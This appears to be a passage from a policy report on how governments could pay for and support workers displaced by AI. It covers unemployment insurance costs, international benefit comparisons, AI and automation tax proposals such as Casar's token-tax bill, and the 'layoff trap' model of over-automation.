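Eight million is 5% of US jobs. These rough calculations overstate the cost to the extent that some people would find work sooner, not claim benefits or live in states with shorter benefit limits, and understate it if the claimants had been well paid. About six million extra claimants would use up the national total.

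The national total is the wrong comparison, though, because one state's fund cannot pay another's claims. Job losses from AI would probably be concentrated in states with a lot of office work. Colorado's $1.1 billion could pay about 50,000 people the state's highest benefit for 26 weeks. California would have to borrow from the first day, and a million extra claimants there, each receiving the $450 weekly maximum for 26 weeks, would add nearly $12 billion to its debt.

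Federal lending would keep benefits flowing if states ran out of money to pay them. A state can borrow from a federal loan account, which can in turn draw on the Treasury. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Program Outlook* shows that the account held only about $5 billion at the end of the 2025 fiscal year and owed the Treasury $15 billion. But lending on the necessary scale has happened before. Outstanding loans reached $54.7 billion in April 2021, and states' regular benefits cost $125 billion in the 2020 fiscal year, more than the largest sum in the table, not counting the supplements that Congress funded.

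States must repay the loans, and much of the money comes from employers. If a state still owes money after about two years, its employers lose part of a federal tax credit. This raises their federal tax by 0.3% of the first $7,000 of each worker's pay, and by another 0.3% for each further year. Melhorn (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, estimates that California's employers will pay $126 per worker in 2026, three times the normal $42. Unless Washington waives an additional penalty, the rate for 2026 could reach 5.9%, or $413 per worker. These increases would make each worker more expensive to employ while the state was trying to preserve jobs.

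States can also get out of debt by cutting benefits. Many did this after the recession of 2007-09 emptied their funds, and most of the cuts to how long benefits last date from then. Borrowing would protect people displaced at the start of an AI shock, but those displaced three or four years later might get smaller benefits for fewer weeks.

The stress test looks manageable mostly because of the 26-week limit on benefits. If eight million people could not find work and drew the average benefit all year, it would cost about $205 billion, roughly 0.6% of US output. The federal government could afford that, but the insurance system's own taxes, which raise about $45 billion a year for the states, would not cover it.

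States would also have to process the claims. CBS News' *California EDD faces surge in claims as residents struggle to get benefits* (2026) reported that in August 2026 some Californians were already struggling to get help from the state's benefits agency as claims rose. In June, the Labor Department told states that it could withhold the federal grants that pay for running the system if they failed to combat fraud, according to CapRadio's *US tells states to deal with unemployment fraud* (2026). Perez adds that the Trump administration cancelled grants for modernising the states' systems. Stricter fraud checks with the same staff and old software would slow payments.

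### What other countries would pay

Other rich countries insure the same risk in quite different ways.

| Country | Main benefit | Longest duration | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 90% of pay, up to a cap | Two years | Means-tested aid |
| Germany | 60% of take-home pay, or 67% for parents | One year, or up to two for older workers | Means-tested aid, including rent |
| United Kingdom | Flat payment of under £100 a week | Six months | Means-tested Universal Credit |
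| United States | About half of pay, up to a state cap | 26 weeks in most states | Food aid, and little or no cash for adults without children |

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, compares unemployment benefits by net replacement rates, meaning income out of work as a percentage of income in work, after taxes and benefits. For a single person on the average wage who has been out of work for two months, the rate is about 60% in Germany, a little lower in Denmark because benefits are capped, and under 20% in the United Kingdom before any help with rent. Danes on lower wages keep roughly four-fifths of their income. The OECD's American figure follows the rules of one state, Michigan, whose cap was $362 a week until the end of 2024 and is now $530, so the figure changes with Michigan's policy and is a poor guide to benefits in Florida.

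For the kind of worker AI might displace, Germany is probably the most generous of the four. Its 60% rate applies to pay of up to about €100,000 a year, so most programmers would get the full rate. Denmark insures only people who have joined an unemployment fund, but new graduates, whom American insurance misses, can join and receive a reduced rate for up to a year. The United Kingdom is less generous to high earners than almost any American state. Its means-tested aid has no time limit, but people with savings above £16,000 do not qualify. Displaced workers keep their health cover in all three European countries.

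Replacement rates describe one person with a full entitlement. Dolls, Fuest and Peichl (2012), in *Automatic Stabilizers and Economic Crisis*, estimated how much of a whole population's lost income would be absorbed by taxes and benefits. They used household survey data and the tax and benefit rules of 19 European Union countries and the United States to simulate two falls in income. In one, everyone's income fell by 5%. In the other, enough people lost their jobs to reduce total income by the same amount.

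When everyone lost 5% of their income, tax and benefit systems absorbed 38% of the loss in the EU and 32% in the United States. When the loss came through unemployment, they absorbed 47% and 34%. American taxes cushion a general pay cut nearly as well as European ones. The EU and the United States differ most in the cash benefits they pay to people without jobs, and job loss is the case that matters here. Within the EU, the cushioning was much weaker in the south and east than in the north.

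The American 34% is about twice the one-sixth that transfers replaced in areas hit by imports or recessions. Much of the difference comes from lower tax bills, which the one-sixth leaves out. The simulation also assumes people receive the benefits they are entitled to, while in practice many don't apply, and it covers the early part of a shock, before benefits expire. It uses rules from 2007, when every state still offered 26 weeks of unemployment benefits. This suggests that 34% is the upper end of the share of lost income the American system would absorb after a lasting loss of jobs.

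### Do rich countries already know how to do this?

Matt Bruenig, who writes on welfare policy, thinks people worried about AI unemployment are looking for new answers to a solved problem. The Argument republished his March essay in September 2026 (Bruenig (2026), in *Labor-saving technologies 🤝 the welfare state*). Its senior editor, John Thomason, noted in the introduction, as Bruenig often does, that most Americans do not have a job at any given time, because they are children, pensioners, carers or students, or are ill or between jobs.

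Bruenig argues that every capitalist economy leaves many people with little income of their own, because ownership is concentrated and a large part of the population cannot work at any given time. AI would add to their number, but Americans already go from a job to joblessness over 60 million times a year. He thinks the remedy is the same whatever the cause. Countries can tax, pay generous unemployment benefits, and provide child allowances, health care and education to everyone whether or not they work. He also proposes more social ownership and targeted corporate taxes to address the concentration of ownership.

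He seems to be right about the arithmetic. About 53% of US residents have no job, and if eight million workers lost theirs, the figure would be about 55%. A country that supports the 53% might well manage 55%, and if AI raised output at the same time, there would be more to share. The stress test's $205 billion a year is a large sum, but an ordinary one for a modern welfare state. Losses as large as those Amodei or Sanders's office describe would be harder to cover, because wage tax revenue would shrink as claims grew.

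But the 53% who don't work don't live on anything that a displaced 45-year-old could claim. Children live mainly on their parents' wages. Pensioners draw Social Security, which depends on decades of contributions and starts at 62 at the earliest. For healthy working-age adults without young children, American benefits are designed for a quick return to work, and almost nothing is available after 26 weeks. The 53% are therefore good evidence that a rich country can afford to support many people who don't work, but not that the United States has a programme that would support displaced workers in this group.

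Denmark comes much closer to what Bruenig has in mind, and its benefits would support most displaced workers through a long search or a period of retraining. But its insurance ends after two years, and the aid that follows depends on a spouse's income. No country in the table pays an earnings-related benefit indefinitely to people of working age who are able to work. If AI permanently ended some people's job prospects, Denmark would need new rules too, though fewer of them.

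The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* makes a narrower case, calling unemployment insurance a "boring, scalable solution" that already exists in all 50 states and praising policy that is automatic and copes with many kinds of shock. That is a good reason to build on the programme, but it poorly describes how the programme works in Florida, or an extension that Congress has had to replace nine times. Equitable Growth supports longer and higher benefits but doubts that even a reformed system could handle a permanent change in which jobs exist.

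Bruenig's claim is about which policies work, and he does not predict that Americans will adopt them, which Thomason's introduction calls "another matter entirely". In the discouraging poll that prompted the essay, the Democratic firm Blue Rose Research found that 54% of Americans wanted the government to respond to AI unemployment by creating well-paid jobs, while 17% preferred direct income support. An economist interviewed in Platformer's *An economist's case against the AI jobs-pocalypse* doubts the predictions of mass job loss but considers the country "woefully unprepared" for it, and says it already has plenty of people out of work whom it has chosen not to help. Congress made that choice again in 2025 by tightening food and medical aid when unemployment was close to 4% and warnings about AI and jobs were already in the news.

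## Could governments still raise the money, and should they tax automation itself?

Congress would need money to support displaced workers more generously, but most federal revenue comes from the wages that automation would reduce. Brookings' *Future tax policy* puts labour's share of that revenue at about three-quarters. RAND's *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor* (Price and Suresh, 2026) puts it at 84%, which is an upper limit because it includes all individual income tax, even on dividends and capital gains. In Britain, income tax and national insurance made up 42% of tax revenue in 2024/25, according to Transformer's *Why we need to think about taxing AI*. Britain also has a broad tax on spending, which the US federal government lacks.

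Revenue depends most on the kind of job that AI might take. A single programmer on $130,000 pays about $20,000 in federal income tax, nearly six times as much as a clerk on $47,000. Price and Suresh therefore expect the loss of well-paid office jobs to reduce revenue disproportionately.

### What a ten-point fall in the labour share would cost

In May 2026 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank, argued that this worry is overblown. ITIF's *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income* starts from federal revenue of $4.7 trillion (about 17% of output), a labour share of 57% and a tax rate of 17% on labour income. If the labour share fell by ten points and output stayed the same, income worth 10% of output would go to owners of capital instead of workers. At ITIF's tax rate, the government would lose 1.7% of output, or a tenth of its revenue.

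ITIF's 17% tax rate on labour's 57% of output would raise only 57% of revenue. If labour provides three-quarters of revenue, the rate must be about 22%, and the loss of revenue is larger than ITIF estimates. But ITIF counts no tax on the extra capital income, although its owners would pay some, and this makes its estimate of the loss too high. Price and Suresh estimate that corporate tax rates would have to roughly double to match the tax on labour, so the last row of the table taxes the extra capital income at half the rate on wages.

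| Assumption | Revenue if output is flat | Revenue after ten years of 2% growth |
|---|---|---|
| No fall in the labour share | No change | +22% |
| Ten-point fall, wages taxed at 17%, extra capital income untaxed | -10% | +10% |
| Ten-point fall, wages taxed at 22%, extra capital income untaxed | -13% | +6% |
| Ten-point fall, wages taxed at 22%, extra capital income taxed at 11% | -7% | +14% |

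With flat output, the revenue loss is about $300 billion to $600 billion a year. Even the low end exceeds the $205 billion it would cost to pay eight million people the average unemployment benefit for a year. With ordinary growth, revenue still rises over the decade, but more slowly than the economy.

ITIF estimates that revenue would drop below its starting level only if the labour share fell from 57% to 52% in the first year and kept falling to about 21% by the tenth. It considers such a collapse close to implausible, because the labour share has fallen by an average of only 0.1 percentage points a year over the past 73 years.

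The calculation is correct, but the test is too easy to pass because it doesn't adjust for inflation. ITIF's figures imply growth of about 4.5% a year, including inflation, so revenue that stayed at $4.7 trillion for ten years would buy much less at the end. With real growth of 2%, the labour share would only have to fall to about 39% for revenue to buy less after ten years than at the start. That is still a very large fall, but pensions and health care tend to cost more as an economy grows, so a government can run short of money long before its revenue starts to shrink.

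ITIF's better argument is that displaced workers will find other jobs and keep paying tax. Many will, but the Pennsylvania workers who lost steady jobs earned a quarter less in the long run, and so paid less tax. The Cato Institute (2026) adds that labour's share of income after depreciation is near its historical average, which is a good reason not to assume that the decline has already begun.

Faster growth could also make up for a falling labour share. Output would have to rise by 7% to 15% to offset the ten-point fall in the table. Whether output rises that much depends on how much money the machines save, as the effect on wages did. In the earlier example, where machines take over six of people's 60 tasks, a 30% cut in the cost of those tasks would reduce revenue by about 4% at ITIF's tax rate, while a 90% cut would raise it by about 8%.

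Forecasts of how AI would affect tax revenue vary widely. TaxProf Blog's *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System* (2026) reports a projection by Iselin and Nunn that rapid AI growth would add up to $216 billion, or 3.3%, to federal revenue by 2030. The gain would be about twice as large if the labour share did not fall. Windfall Trust's *When AI Grows the Economy but Shrinks the Tax Base* simulates six scenarios for an average OECD country, in which revenue over ten years ranges from roughly flat to 15% lower. Counting support for displaced workers, the worst case is a 28% decline. Price and Suresh argue that revenue could also fall if competition drove the price of AI down to what it costs to run, because prices and profits would fall across the economy, leaving less corporate income to tax.

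### Taxing what people spend

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, consider what a government should tax instead of wages at two stages of automation. In the first, machines do more and more of the work but people still do most of the spending. In the second, AI systems also use up a growing part of what they produce, for example by building more AI. Korinek is an unpaid adviser to Anthropic, one of the companies that an AI tax would affect.

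They first calculate the most that a tax on wages could raise. Higher taxes bring in more from each hour of work but lead people to work less, so there is a limit:

*highest possible revenue ÷ output = labour share ÷ (1 + ε × labour share)*

Here ε measures how strongly people cut their hours when they keep less of their pay. If ε is 0.5, wage taxes could raise at most 46% of output when the labour share is 60%, but under 10% of output when the labour share is 10%. The United States collects about a quarter of output in tax at all levels of government. Wage taxes alone could raise that much only if the labour share stayed above about 29%, and at that share the tax rate would have to be nearly 90%.

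For the first stage, Korinek and Lockwood recommend a tax on consumption, such as the value-added tax (VAT) that most rich countries already charge. People pay it when they spend, whether the money came from wages, dividends or savings. A permanent 25% tax on spending has the same effect as a 20% tax on all wages plus a one-off 20% levy on existing wealth. Because it also falls on wealth, it still raises money when wages shrink, but pensioners who saved out of taxed wages would pay again when they spent their savings.

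A tax on the returns to capital reaches the same owners but discourages saving. If someone saves $100 for thirty years at 5%, it grows to $432. If the state takes 40% of the return each year, it grows to only $243, which leaves the saver 44% less to spend. Someone who spends the $100 at once loses nothing to this tax, whereas a consumption tax at a constant rate takes the same share from both. Korinek and Lockwood would therefore tax ordinary returns only if evasion or administrative costs limited how much a consumption tax could raise.

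On its own, a consumption tax takes a larger share of a poor household's income than of a rich one's, because poor households spend nearly everything they earn. Korinek and Lockwood solve this by paying everyone the same sum out of the revenue. With a 25% tax and a payment of $10,000, someone who buys $20,000 of goods gains $5,000 overall, and someone who buys $200,000 loses $40,000. But the rate would have to be high. They roughly estimate that replacing all American taxes with a consumption tax would require a rate of about 37.5%, before any new spending on displaced workers.

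Weinzierl, in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood* (National Bureau of Economic Research, 2025), considers this stage less radical than Korinek and Lockwood do. Most rich countries have a VAT, and American tax breaks for saving already make the income tax resemble a consumption tax for most households. Weinzierl thinks it is harder to support people who lose their careers, and he doubts that a universal basic income (UBI) would be enough.

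### Taxing rents

The state can take much of an economic rent without discouraging anyone from working or investing, because the asset or firm would stay in use anyway. For example, a tax on bare land doesn't reduce the amount of land. Korinek and Lockwood list other assets of this kind that may become valuable in an AI economy, such as radio spectrum, satellite orbits, deposits of rare earths and datasets that nobody can copy. They apply the same reasoning to monopoly profits.

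In practice, rent is hard to distinguish from the reward for taking a risk. Suppose ten companies each spend $1 billion developing an AI model. Nine fail, and the tenth earns $12 billion. The winner's $11 billion profit looks like rent, but the ten companies together made only a 20% return. If investors had expected the state to take all of the winner's profit, they would not have funded any of the ten.

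A cash-flow tax is one way around this. The company deducts the full cost of an investment at once, gets no deduction for interest, and pays tax on whatever the investment later brings in. At a 50% rate, the state in effect pays half the cost of a $100 investment and takes half the proceeds. An investment that returns $105 still earns the company 5% on its $50, so it remains worth making. If the investment returns $150, the state gets $75 for the $50 it put in. To treat successful and failing companies alike, the state would have to refund part of the losses of those that fail, which few governments like to do.

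The case for taxing rents is strongest if a handful of AI companies earn very large profits. In Wossnig's simulation, the AI owners' rent could reach about a quarter of output, roughly what American governments at all levels now collect in tax. If competition keeps profits low, there is little rent to tax, and customers gain through lower prices instead.

### When AI systems do the spending

A consumption tax would miss income that nobody spends. In Korinek and Lockwood's second stage, most output goes into more machines, either because a few owners already have all they want or because AI systems control the capital themselves. They compare taxing these machines to harvesting a growing tree, where taking more this year leaves a smaller tree next year.

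In the simplest version of the model, the best annual tax on AI capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly estimated at about 4%. If the capital stock grows by 20% a year before tax, a 4% tax on $100 of capital gives people $4.80 in the first year, and the stock grows by about 15% after tax. A 10% tax gives them $12, but the stock grows by only 8%. After about fourteen years the lower tax pays out more each year, and after twenty it pays $81 a year, compared with $56 under the higher tax. The best rate depends on how much people value extra consumption once they are rich, and under another standard assumption about this it is about 11%.

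Weinzierl raises a more basic objection, asking why AI would let people tax it at all if they did not control it. If people still control it, he sees little difficulty, because most countries already tax capital and a world of such abundance could easily tolerate taxes that discourage some investment. He adds that taxing the owners would help persuade everyone else that the system is legitimate, a benefit standard tax theory leaves out. Korinek and Lockwood's calculation assumes that people can tax AI, so the second stage is a useful guide to tax rates if people stay in charge, but of little use otherwise.

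### Robots, chips and tokens

Most proposals to tax AI are more specific and would tax robots, computing hardware ("compute") or tokens, the small chunks of text and other data by which companies measure and sell AI use. Korinek and Lockwood judge each tax by whether it falls on things people consume or on things firms use in production.

| Tax | While people do most of the spending | When AI systems absorb most resources |
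|---|---|---|
| Robots or compute | A fallback if consumption taxes raise too little, because it discourages investment | A main source of revenue |
| Tokens | Useful if only consumers pay and businesses are exempt | Misses most of what AI systems do |
| Digital or robot services sold to households | Useful, and easy to add to an existing VAT | Misses most of what AI systems do |

The reason for exempting businesses is that a tax on inputs can lead firms to choose a more wasteful way of doing the same thing. Suppose a task costs $75 if a person does it and $70 if AI does. A 10% tax raises the price of AI to $77, so the firm keeps the person. The task then uses $5 more in resources, and the state collects nothing from the tax.

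To the person who kept the job, that outcome is the purpose of the tax. A tax on AI tokens that exempted businesses, as Korinek and Lockwood advise, would raise money from personal use of AI but would not slow layoffs. Raising money and protecting jobs require different taxes, and politicians often promise both.

Growiec and colleagues reach a different conclusion about chips and robots. They expect nearly all income to go to the owners of this hardware once AI can do everything. If they are right, only policies that redistribute the hardware, or the income from it, would do much to reduce inequality. They favour a UBI funded by capital taxes, or giving everyone a share of the capital. They disagree with Korinek and Lockwood partly because they ask what would reduce inequality and do not try to work out how much each tax would reduce investment.

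A separate complaint is that the tax code already favours machines. Employers pay payroll tax on wages but not on AI services, a point that OnLabor, a blog on labour law, attributes to Bill Gates and executives at the investment firm Bridgewater. At the usual US rate of 7.65%, the tax adds $7,650 to the cost of a $100,000 salary and nothing to the cost of $100,000 of AI services. American firms can also write off the full cost of new equipment immediately. According to Korinek and Lockwood, a company that also borrows to buy the equipment and deducts the interest can end up with a subsidy instead of a tax. Removing that subsidy would be worthwhile even for someone who thinks the market should set the pace of automation.

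### How large should a tax on robots be?

Two well-known papers argue for going further and slowing automation, at least a little. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2022) point out in *Should Robots Be Taxed?* that tax offices see what people earn but not why, so a government can't easily give money only to people whose occupation has been automated. A tax on robots can help them indirectly by raising the wages of routine workers relative to everyone else's.

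In their model, older routine workers can no longer change occupation, while young people choose theirs knowing which jobs robots will take. The robot tax is therefore worthwhile only while those older workers are still in the labour force. It starts at a few per cent, declines as they retire and ends at zero. A permanent tax would keep encouraging young people to enter jobs that machines do better.

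Costinot and Werning (2023), in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, develop a formula for the best tax on robots. It uses estimates of how robots affect people at different wage levels, and with American evidence it gives a tax of about 1% to 4%. They also find that the best rate may fall as automation spreads, even while inequality rises.

The rates are low because the waste from a tax grows much faster than the tax, while the help for routine workers grows only in proportion to it. A 1% tax deters only the robots that were barely worth buying, so society loses almost nothing without them. A 10% tax deters about ten times as many robots, and the average one would have saved about ten times as much, so the waste is about a hundred times larger. Neither paper concerns a technology that could replace most office workers at once, and Guerreiro and colleagues' result depends on young people being able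 to go into other kinds of work.

### The layoff trap

In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) argue for a much larger tax. In their view, competing firms automate too much even by their own standards, because each ignores the customers its layoffs take away from the others.

Their model has N identical firms that sell the same product at the same price. For each task, a firm can pay a worker the wage or use AI at a lower cost. AI gets steadily harder to fit into further tasks, so the cost of integrating each one rises with the share already automated.

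Now suppose one firm replaces one more worker. It saves the wage minus the cost of the AI. The worker loses income, and some of that income would have been spent on the industry's product:

*lost demand = wage × share of lost income not replaced × share of income spent in the industry*

The product's price falls until customers buy everything on sale, so every firm's revenue drops by the same amount. The firm that laid off the worker keeps the whole cost saving but bears only 1/N of the lost demand. It therefore goes on automating until the next integration cost equals

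*cost saving - lost demand ÷ N*

If all firms decided together, they would count the whole loss and stop earlier, when the next integration cost equals

*cost saving - lost demand*

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas illustrate this with an example in which AI costs 30% of the wage, workers spend half their income in the industry, and new jobs or benefits replace 30% of the income displaced workers lose. If the wage for a task is $100, the firm saves $70 by automating it, and demand in the industry falls by $35 ($100 × 0.7 × 0.5).

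| Number of firms | Lost demand that the firm bears | Gain it sees from one more automated task, before integration costs | Automation compared with the jointly best rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $35 | $35 | 1 times |
| 2 | $17.50 | $52.50 | 1.5 times |
| 7 | $5 | $65 | 1.9 times |
| Very many | Close to $0 | $70 | 2 times |

Suppose fitting AI into the last task costs a full wage. Firms would do best together by automating 35% of tasks, but with many competitors, each automates 70%. At 35%, each firm's profit would rise by about 6% of its original wage bill, and workers' income would fall by 25%. At 70%, profit does not rise at all, because lower prices and integration costs use up the whole saving from automation, and workers' income falls by 49%.

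Firms may still automate even if they all foresee that the layoffs will reduce consumer spending. A firm that holds back still loses sales when workers laid off elsewhere spend less, and it saves nothing on its own wages. An agreement to hold back would fail because each member would gain by breaking it.

A universal basic income (UBI) increases spending by the same amount whatever any one firm does. Each firm's revenue rises, but by automating one more task a firm still gains $70 minus its small share of the lost demand. Firms therefore automate just as much as before, although people have more to live on.

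A profit tax does not change the rate of automation. If the state takes 30% of profit, automating a task that would have raised profit by $10 raises it by $7, and automating one that would have lost $10 loses $7. Anything worth automating before the tax is therefore still worth automating.

Payments that go only to displaced workers, by contrast, replace part of the lost spending. If the replacement rate rose from 30% to 65%, the lost demand would halve to $17.50, and firms with many competitors would automate at 1.3 times the jointly best rate instead of twice that rate. In this model, unemployment insurance or wage insurance reduces the harm layoffs do to other firms as well as to the people laid off.

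Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose removing all of the gap with a tax on each automated task, equal to the lost demand that the firm does not bear. In the example with many firms, the tax is $35, which would more than double the price of AI that costs $30. Costinot and Werning's formula supports a tax of only a few per cent.

### Does the trap survive its assumptions?

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think that looking at a single industry understates the problem, since workers laid off by banks also spend less at restaurants. But money that leaves one industry can be spent in another. The firms' savings go to AI companies, chip makers, power plants and shareholders, and most of it is eventually spent or invested. Total demand falls only if the people who receive the money hold on to it, and a central bank can respond to that by cutting interest rates. This argument would be weakest in a rapid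 shock, when interest rates might already be low and the new spending might come years after the layoffs.

The model assumes that owners spend none of their profits on the industry's product, but an extension lets them spend some. In the example, total spending would still fall unless owners spent at least half of every dollar saved through automation. That seems unlikely for most consumer industries, because most shares belong to rich households, which spend less of each extra dollar than poorer ones do.

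Even if owners did spend that much, the formula would still have seven firms automating at 1.75 times the jointly best rate, down from 1.9. Demand would no longer be falling, so something else must explain the gap. The jointly best rate is the one a cartel would choose, because it gives the firms the highest combined profit. Output is fixed in the basic model, so falling demand appears as lower prices, and customers save what firms lose on price. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas count profits and wages in dollars and leave out that saving. They acknowledge the omission for AI that raises output, but it applies to the basic model too. Their finding that competition can wipe out the profits from automation holds, but their claim that everyone ends up poorer is much weaker, at least for people who keep their jobs and can buy the product for less.

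**Fixed wages.** Displaced workers looking for new jobs would push wages down, which would make AI less attractive. If the wage in the example fell from $100 to $80, the saving would drop to $50 and the lost demand to $28. The gap between the rate at which firms automate and the jointly best rate would shrink by a fifth. It would not close until wages were close to the cost of AI, and by then workers would be poor even if they had jobs.

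How much of their lost income displaced workers recover matters more than any of these. If they moved to better-paid jobs, layoffs would raise demand, and the right policy in the model would be to subsidize automation. In the past, displaced workers have mostly gone on to earn less, but a general rise in productivity, which the model leaves out, might make customers richer.

If the model is right, profits should fall in industries with many competing firms at the same time as those firms lay off large numbers of people because of AI. Researchers could look for this pattern in customer support and software services. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say that displacement has not yet been large or fast enough for it to appear, and that they have identified a vulnerability, not a crisis. That is too little evidence to justify a tax that doubles the price of AI, but it is a reason to collect data on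 profits and layoffs.

### A token tax in Congress

Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced a token tax in the House on 6 August 2026. The U.S. Congress' *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026) went to two committees, and by late August it had three co-sponsors, all Democrats, according to *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary by the legislation tracker PRIA.

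Under a bill introduced by Rep. Greg Casar, a company that develops or sells a large AI model would pay a yearly tax of 2% of the market value of the tokens it processes or 3% of its revenue from AI services, whichever is larger. The two measures are meant to stop companies from avoiding the tax by redefining a token, as Casar explains in an interview excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *The AI Token Tax*. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without a seller, so a firm that used one to reduce workforce costs would owe the tax itself, according to the Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026). That rule would be hard to enforce, because a firm could give another reason for not replacing people who leave.

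The starting rates would apply while unemployment is 5% or lower, and would increase if unemployment rose above 5%. All the money would go into a trust fund for a new Work Protection Administration, which would give grants to create jobs in areas such as child care, housing and infrastructure. Casar writes in The American Prospect that the tax should slow job losses and pay for the new jobs.

At its starting rates, the tax would do very little to slow automation or raise money. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's example, a 2% charge on AI that costs $30 is 60 cents. If the seller passed all of it on, the firm's saving would fall from $70 to $69.40, and automation would fall by less than 1%. A year of benefits for eight million people would cost $205 billion. Raising that with a 3% tax on AI companies' revenue would take about $6.8 trillion of sales, which is more than all current federal revenue.

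The bill therefore relies on the higher rates, which depend on a measure of unemployment called U-4. U-4 counts the officially unemployed plus people who have stopped looking because they think no job is available. It leaves out most others who leave the labour force, such as people who retire early, go back to college or stay at home to care for a relative. The economists whom Karger and colleagues surveyed expected unemployment of only about 6% even if AI progressed rapidly, with most of those who left work no longer looking for a job, so the tax might rise only slightly in the situation it was written for. Tying the rate to the share of working-age adults with a job would solve much of this problem, although that share also falls as the population ages.

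Casar argues that taxing tokens is better than taxing profits because AI use would grow along with unemployment, while profits might have nothing to do with AI. But AI use would also grow if the technology mostly helped people do their jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment was flat or rising in occupations where people mainly use AI as an aid. A hospital that uses AI to help its nurses would pay the tax, as would a company that uses AI to replace its call centre.

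Other lawmakers would tax different things, as Leddy reports in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*. Senator Ron Wyden proposes an excise tax on data centre operators and an end to several of their tax breaks. Representative Andrea Salinas would charge data centres one cent per kilowatt-hour of electricity, which she expects to raise $1.76 billion a year. Osmonbekov's *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders wants a one-off 50% tax on three AI companies, paid in shares. Some in the industry also support taxing AI. OpenAI has called for taxes on automated labour and on the returns to AI capital, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Calls for AI Taxes to Protect Safety Nets* reports. Gabriel Weinberg, who founded the search company DuckDuckGo, says the company would willingly pay a 10% token tax.

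Specialists with different politics would rather change how the state taxes capital in general than tax automation itself. Elena Patel and Tracy Gordon of Brookings told lawmakers that a tax on AI alone would slow its adoption and might still raise too little. They suggest a broad reform, since owners of capital already pay lower rates than workers. The left-leaning Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy wants to tax large gains on shares as they build up or when heirs receive them. Under current law, a founder's fortune can pass to heirs without anyone ever paying income tax on a lifetime of gains. The Tax Foundation, which usually favours lower taxes, would keep the write-off for data centres and tax their profits. It warns that a special charge on American data centres could lead companies to build them abroad.

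These broader taxes would also work if the threat turned out to be something other than AI. A tax on large capital gains would raise more if AI made shareholders rich, whatever happened to jobs, and nobody would have to decide which software counts as automation. The tax would raise much less after a stock market crash, so if a crash came while people were losing their jobs, Congress would need to find other revenue or authorize more borrowing.

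## Which works better for displaced people: insurance, cash or jobs?

If Congress found the money, it would still have to decide what to give displaced workers. Insurance replaces part of a worker's lost wages. Cash programmes pay everyone the same amount, whether they work or not. Job programmes hire people who can't find work, or pay employers to hire them.

The schemes differ greatly in cost. The table assumes that eight million people, or 5% of US workers, have lost their jobs, and shows what each scheme would give a clerk who used to earn $47,000.

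| Scheme | What the clerk gets in a year | Total cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Wage insurance covering half of a 25% pay cut | $5,900 on top of a $35,250 wage | $47 billion |
| Today's average unemployment benefit, paid all year | $25,600 | $205 billion |
| A public job at $18 an hour | $37,400 | $400 billion |
| $1,000 a month for every adult | $12,000 | $3.2 trillion |

The wage insurance row assumes that everyone finds a new job, and the unemployment benefit row assumes that nobody does. The public job costs about $50,000 because payroll taxes, supervision and materials add a third to the wage. None of the four figures subtracts the money the government would get back in taxes.

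### Better unemployment insurance

In October 2026 Senator Ron Wyden and three other Democrats published a plan to rebuild unemployment insurance. Their *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would make every state pay benefits for at least 26 weeks. The weekly benefit would be at least 75% of a worker's average weekly pay in their highest-paid recent quarter, up to a cap of at least two-thirds of the state's average wage. States would have until January 2028 to comply.

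This would make the most difference where benefits are lowest. The next table uses the clerk earning $900 a week and the programmer earning $2,500 from the earlier comparison of states. It assumes average weekly wages of about $1,000 in Mississippi and $1,750 in California.

| Share of weekly pay replaced | Clerk now | Clerk under the bill | Programmer now | Programmer under the bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
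| Mississippi | 26% | 74% | 9% | 27% |
| California | 50% | 75% | 18% | 47% |

Under a bill described in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026), unemployment benefits could last for 52 weeks once unemployment reached 8.5%. The federal government would pay the whole cost of the extra weeks, and Congress would not have to pass a new law in each crisis. But the economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected unemployment of only about 6% even with rapid AI progress, which is too low to make the full 52 weeks available.

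The Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026) describes two proposed additions to ordinary insurance. A jobseeker's allowance would cover people whom that insurance misses, such as gig workers. A 2021 version of the plan set the allowance at $250 a week, about what a UBI of $1,000 a month would pay, but only people looking for work would receive it. "Transition Wages" would give workers displaced by AI up to 26 more weeks of income while they retrain.

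State trust funds, most of which are short of reserves, would presumably still pay regular benefits. If the bill raised the average payment by half, supporting eight million people for a year would cost about $300 billion instead of $205 billion. States would have to borrow sooner unless they also raised their very low taxable wage bases.

Some people would rather create a separate programme for workers who lose their jobs to AI. AI Frontiers' *We Need a New Kind of Insurance for AI Job Loss* (2025) proposes one that covers freelancers as well as employees and charges more to companies that adopt a lot of AI. Recipients who went on to earn over $400,000 a year would pay some of the money back. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* argues for better benefits for everyone who loses a job. It warns that it would be hard to define who qualifies for a separate programme,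 and that the programme might lapse when Congress had to renew it.

Under Trade Adjustment Assistance, groups of workers had to petition the government to establish that foreign trade had cost them their jobs, and Congress has let the programme lapse. Proving that AI caused a layoff would be harder, since a firm can attribute it to a reorganisation. The young people who seem to have lost most so far were never hired, so they could not point to a layoff. A general programme therefore looks better, even though it also pays people whom AI did not affect.

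Raising benefits does not help people who never claim them. In *Solidarity Insurance for AI*, Hertel-Fernandez (2026) proposes letting workers choose between the state's unemployment fund and one run by a union or worker centre. The union or worker-centre fund would pay benefits, match people with jobs and arrange training. Employers and workers would finance it through contributions, with federal subsidies. Denmark's unemployment funds, many of them tied to unions, are a working example.

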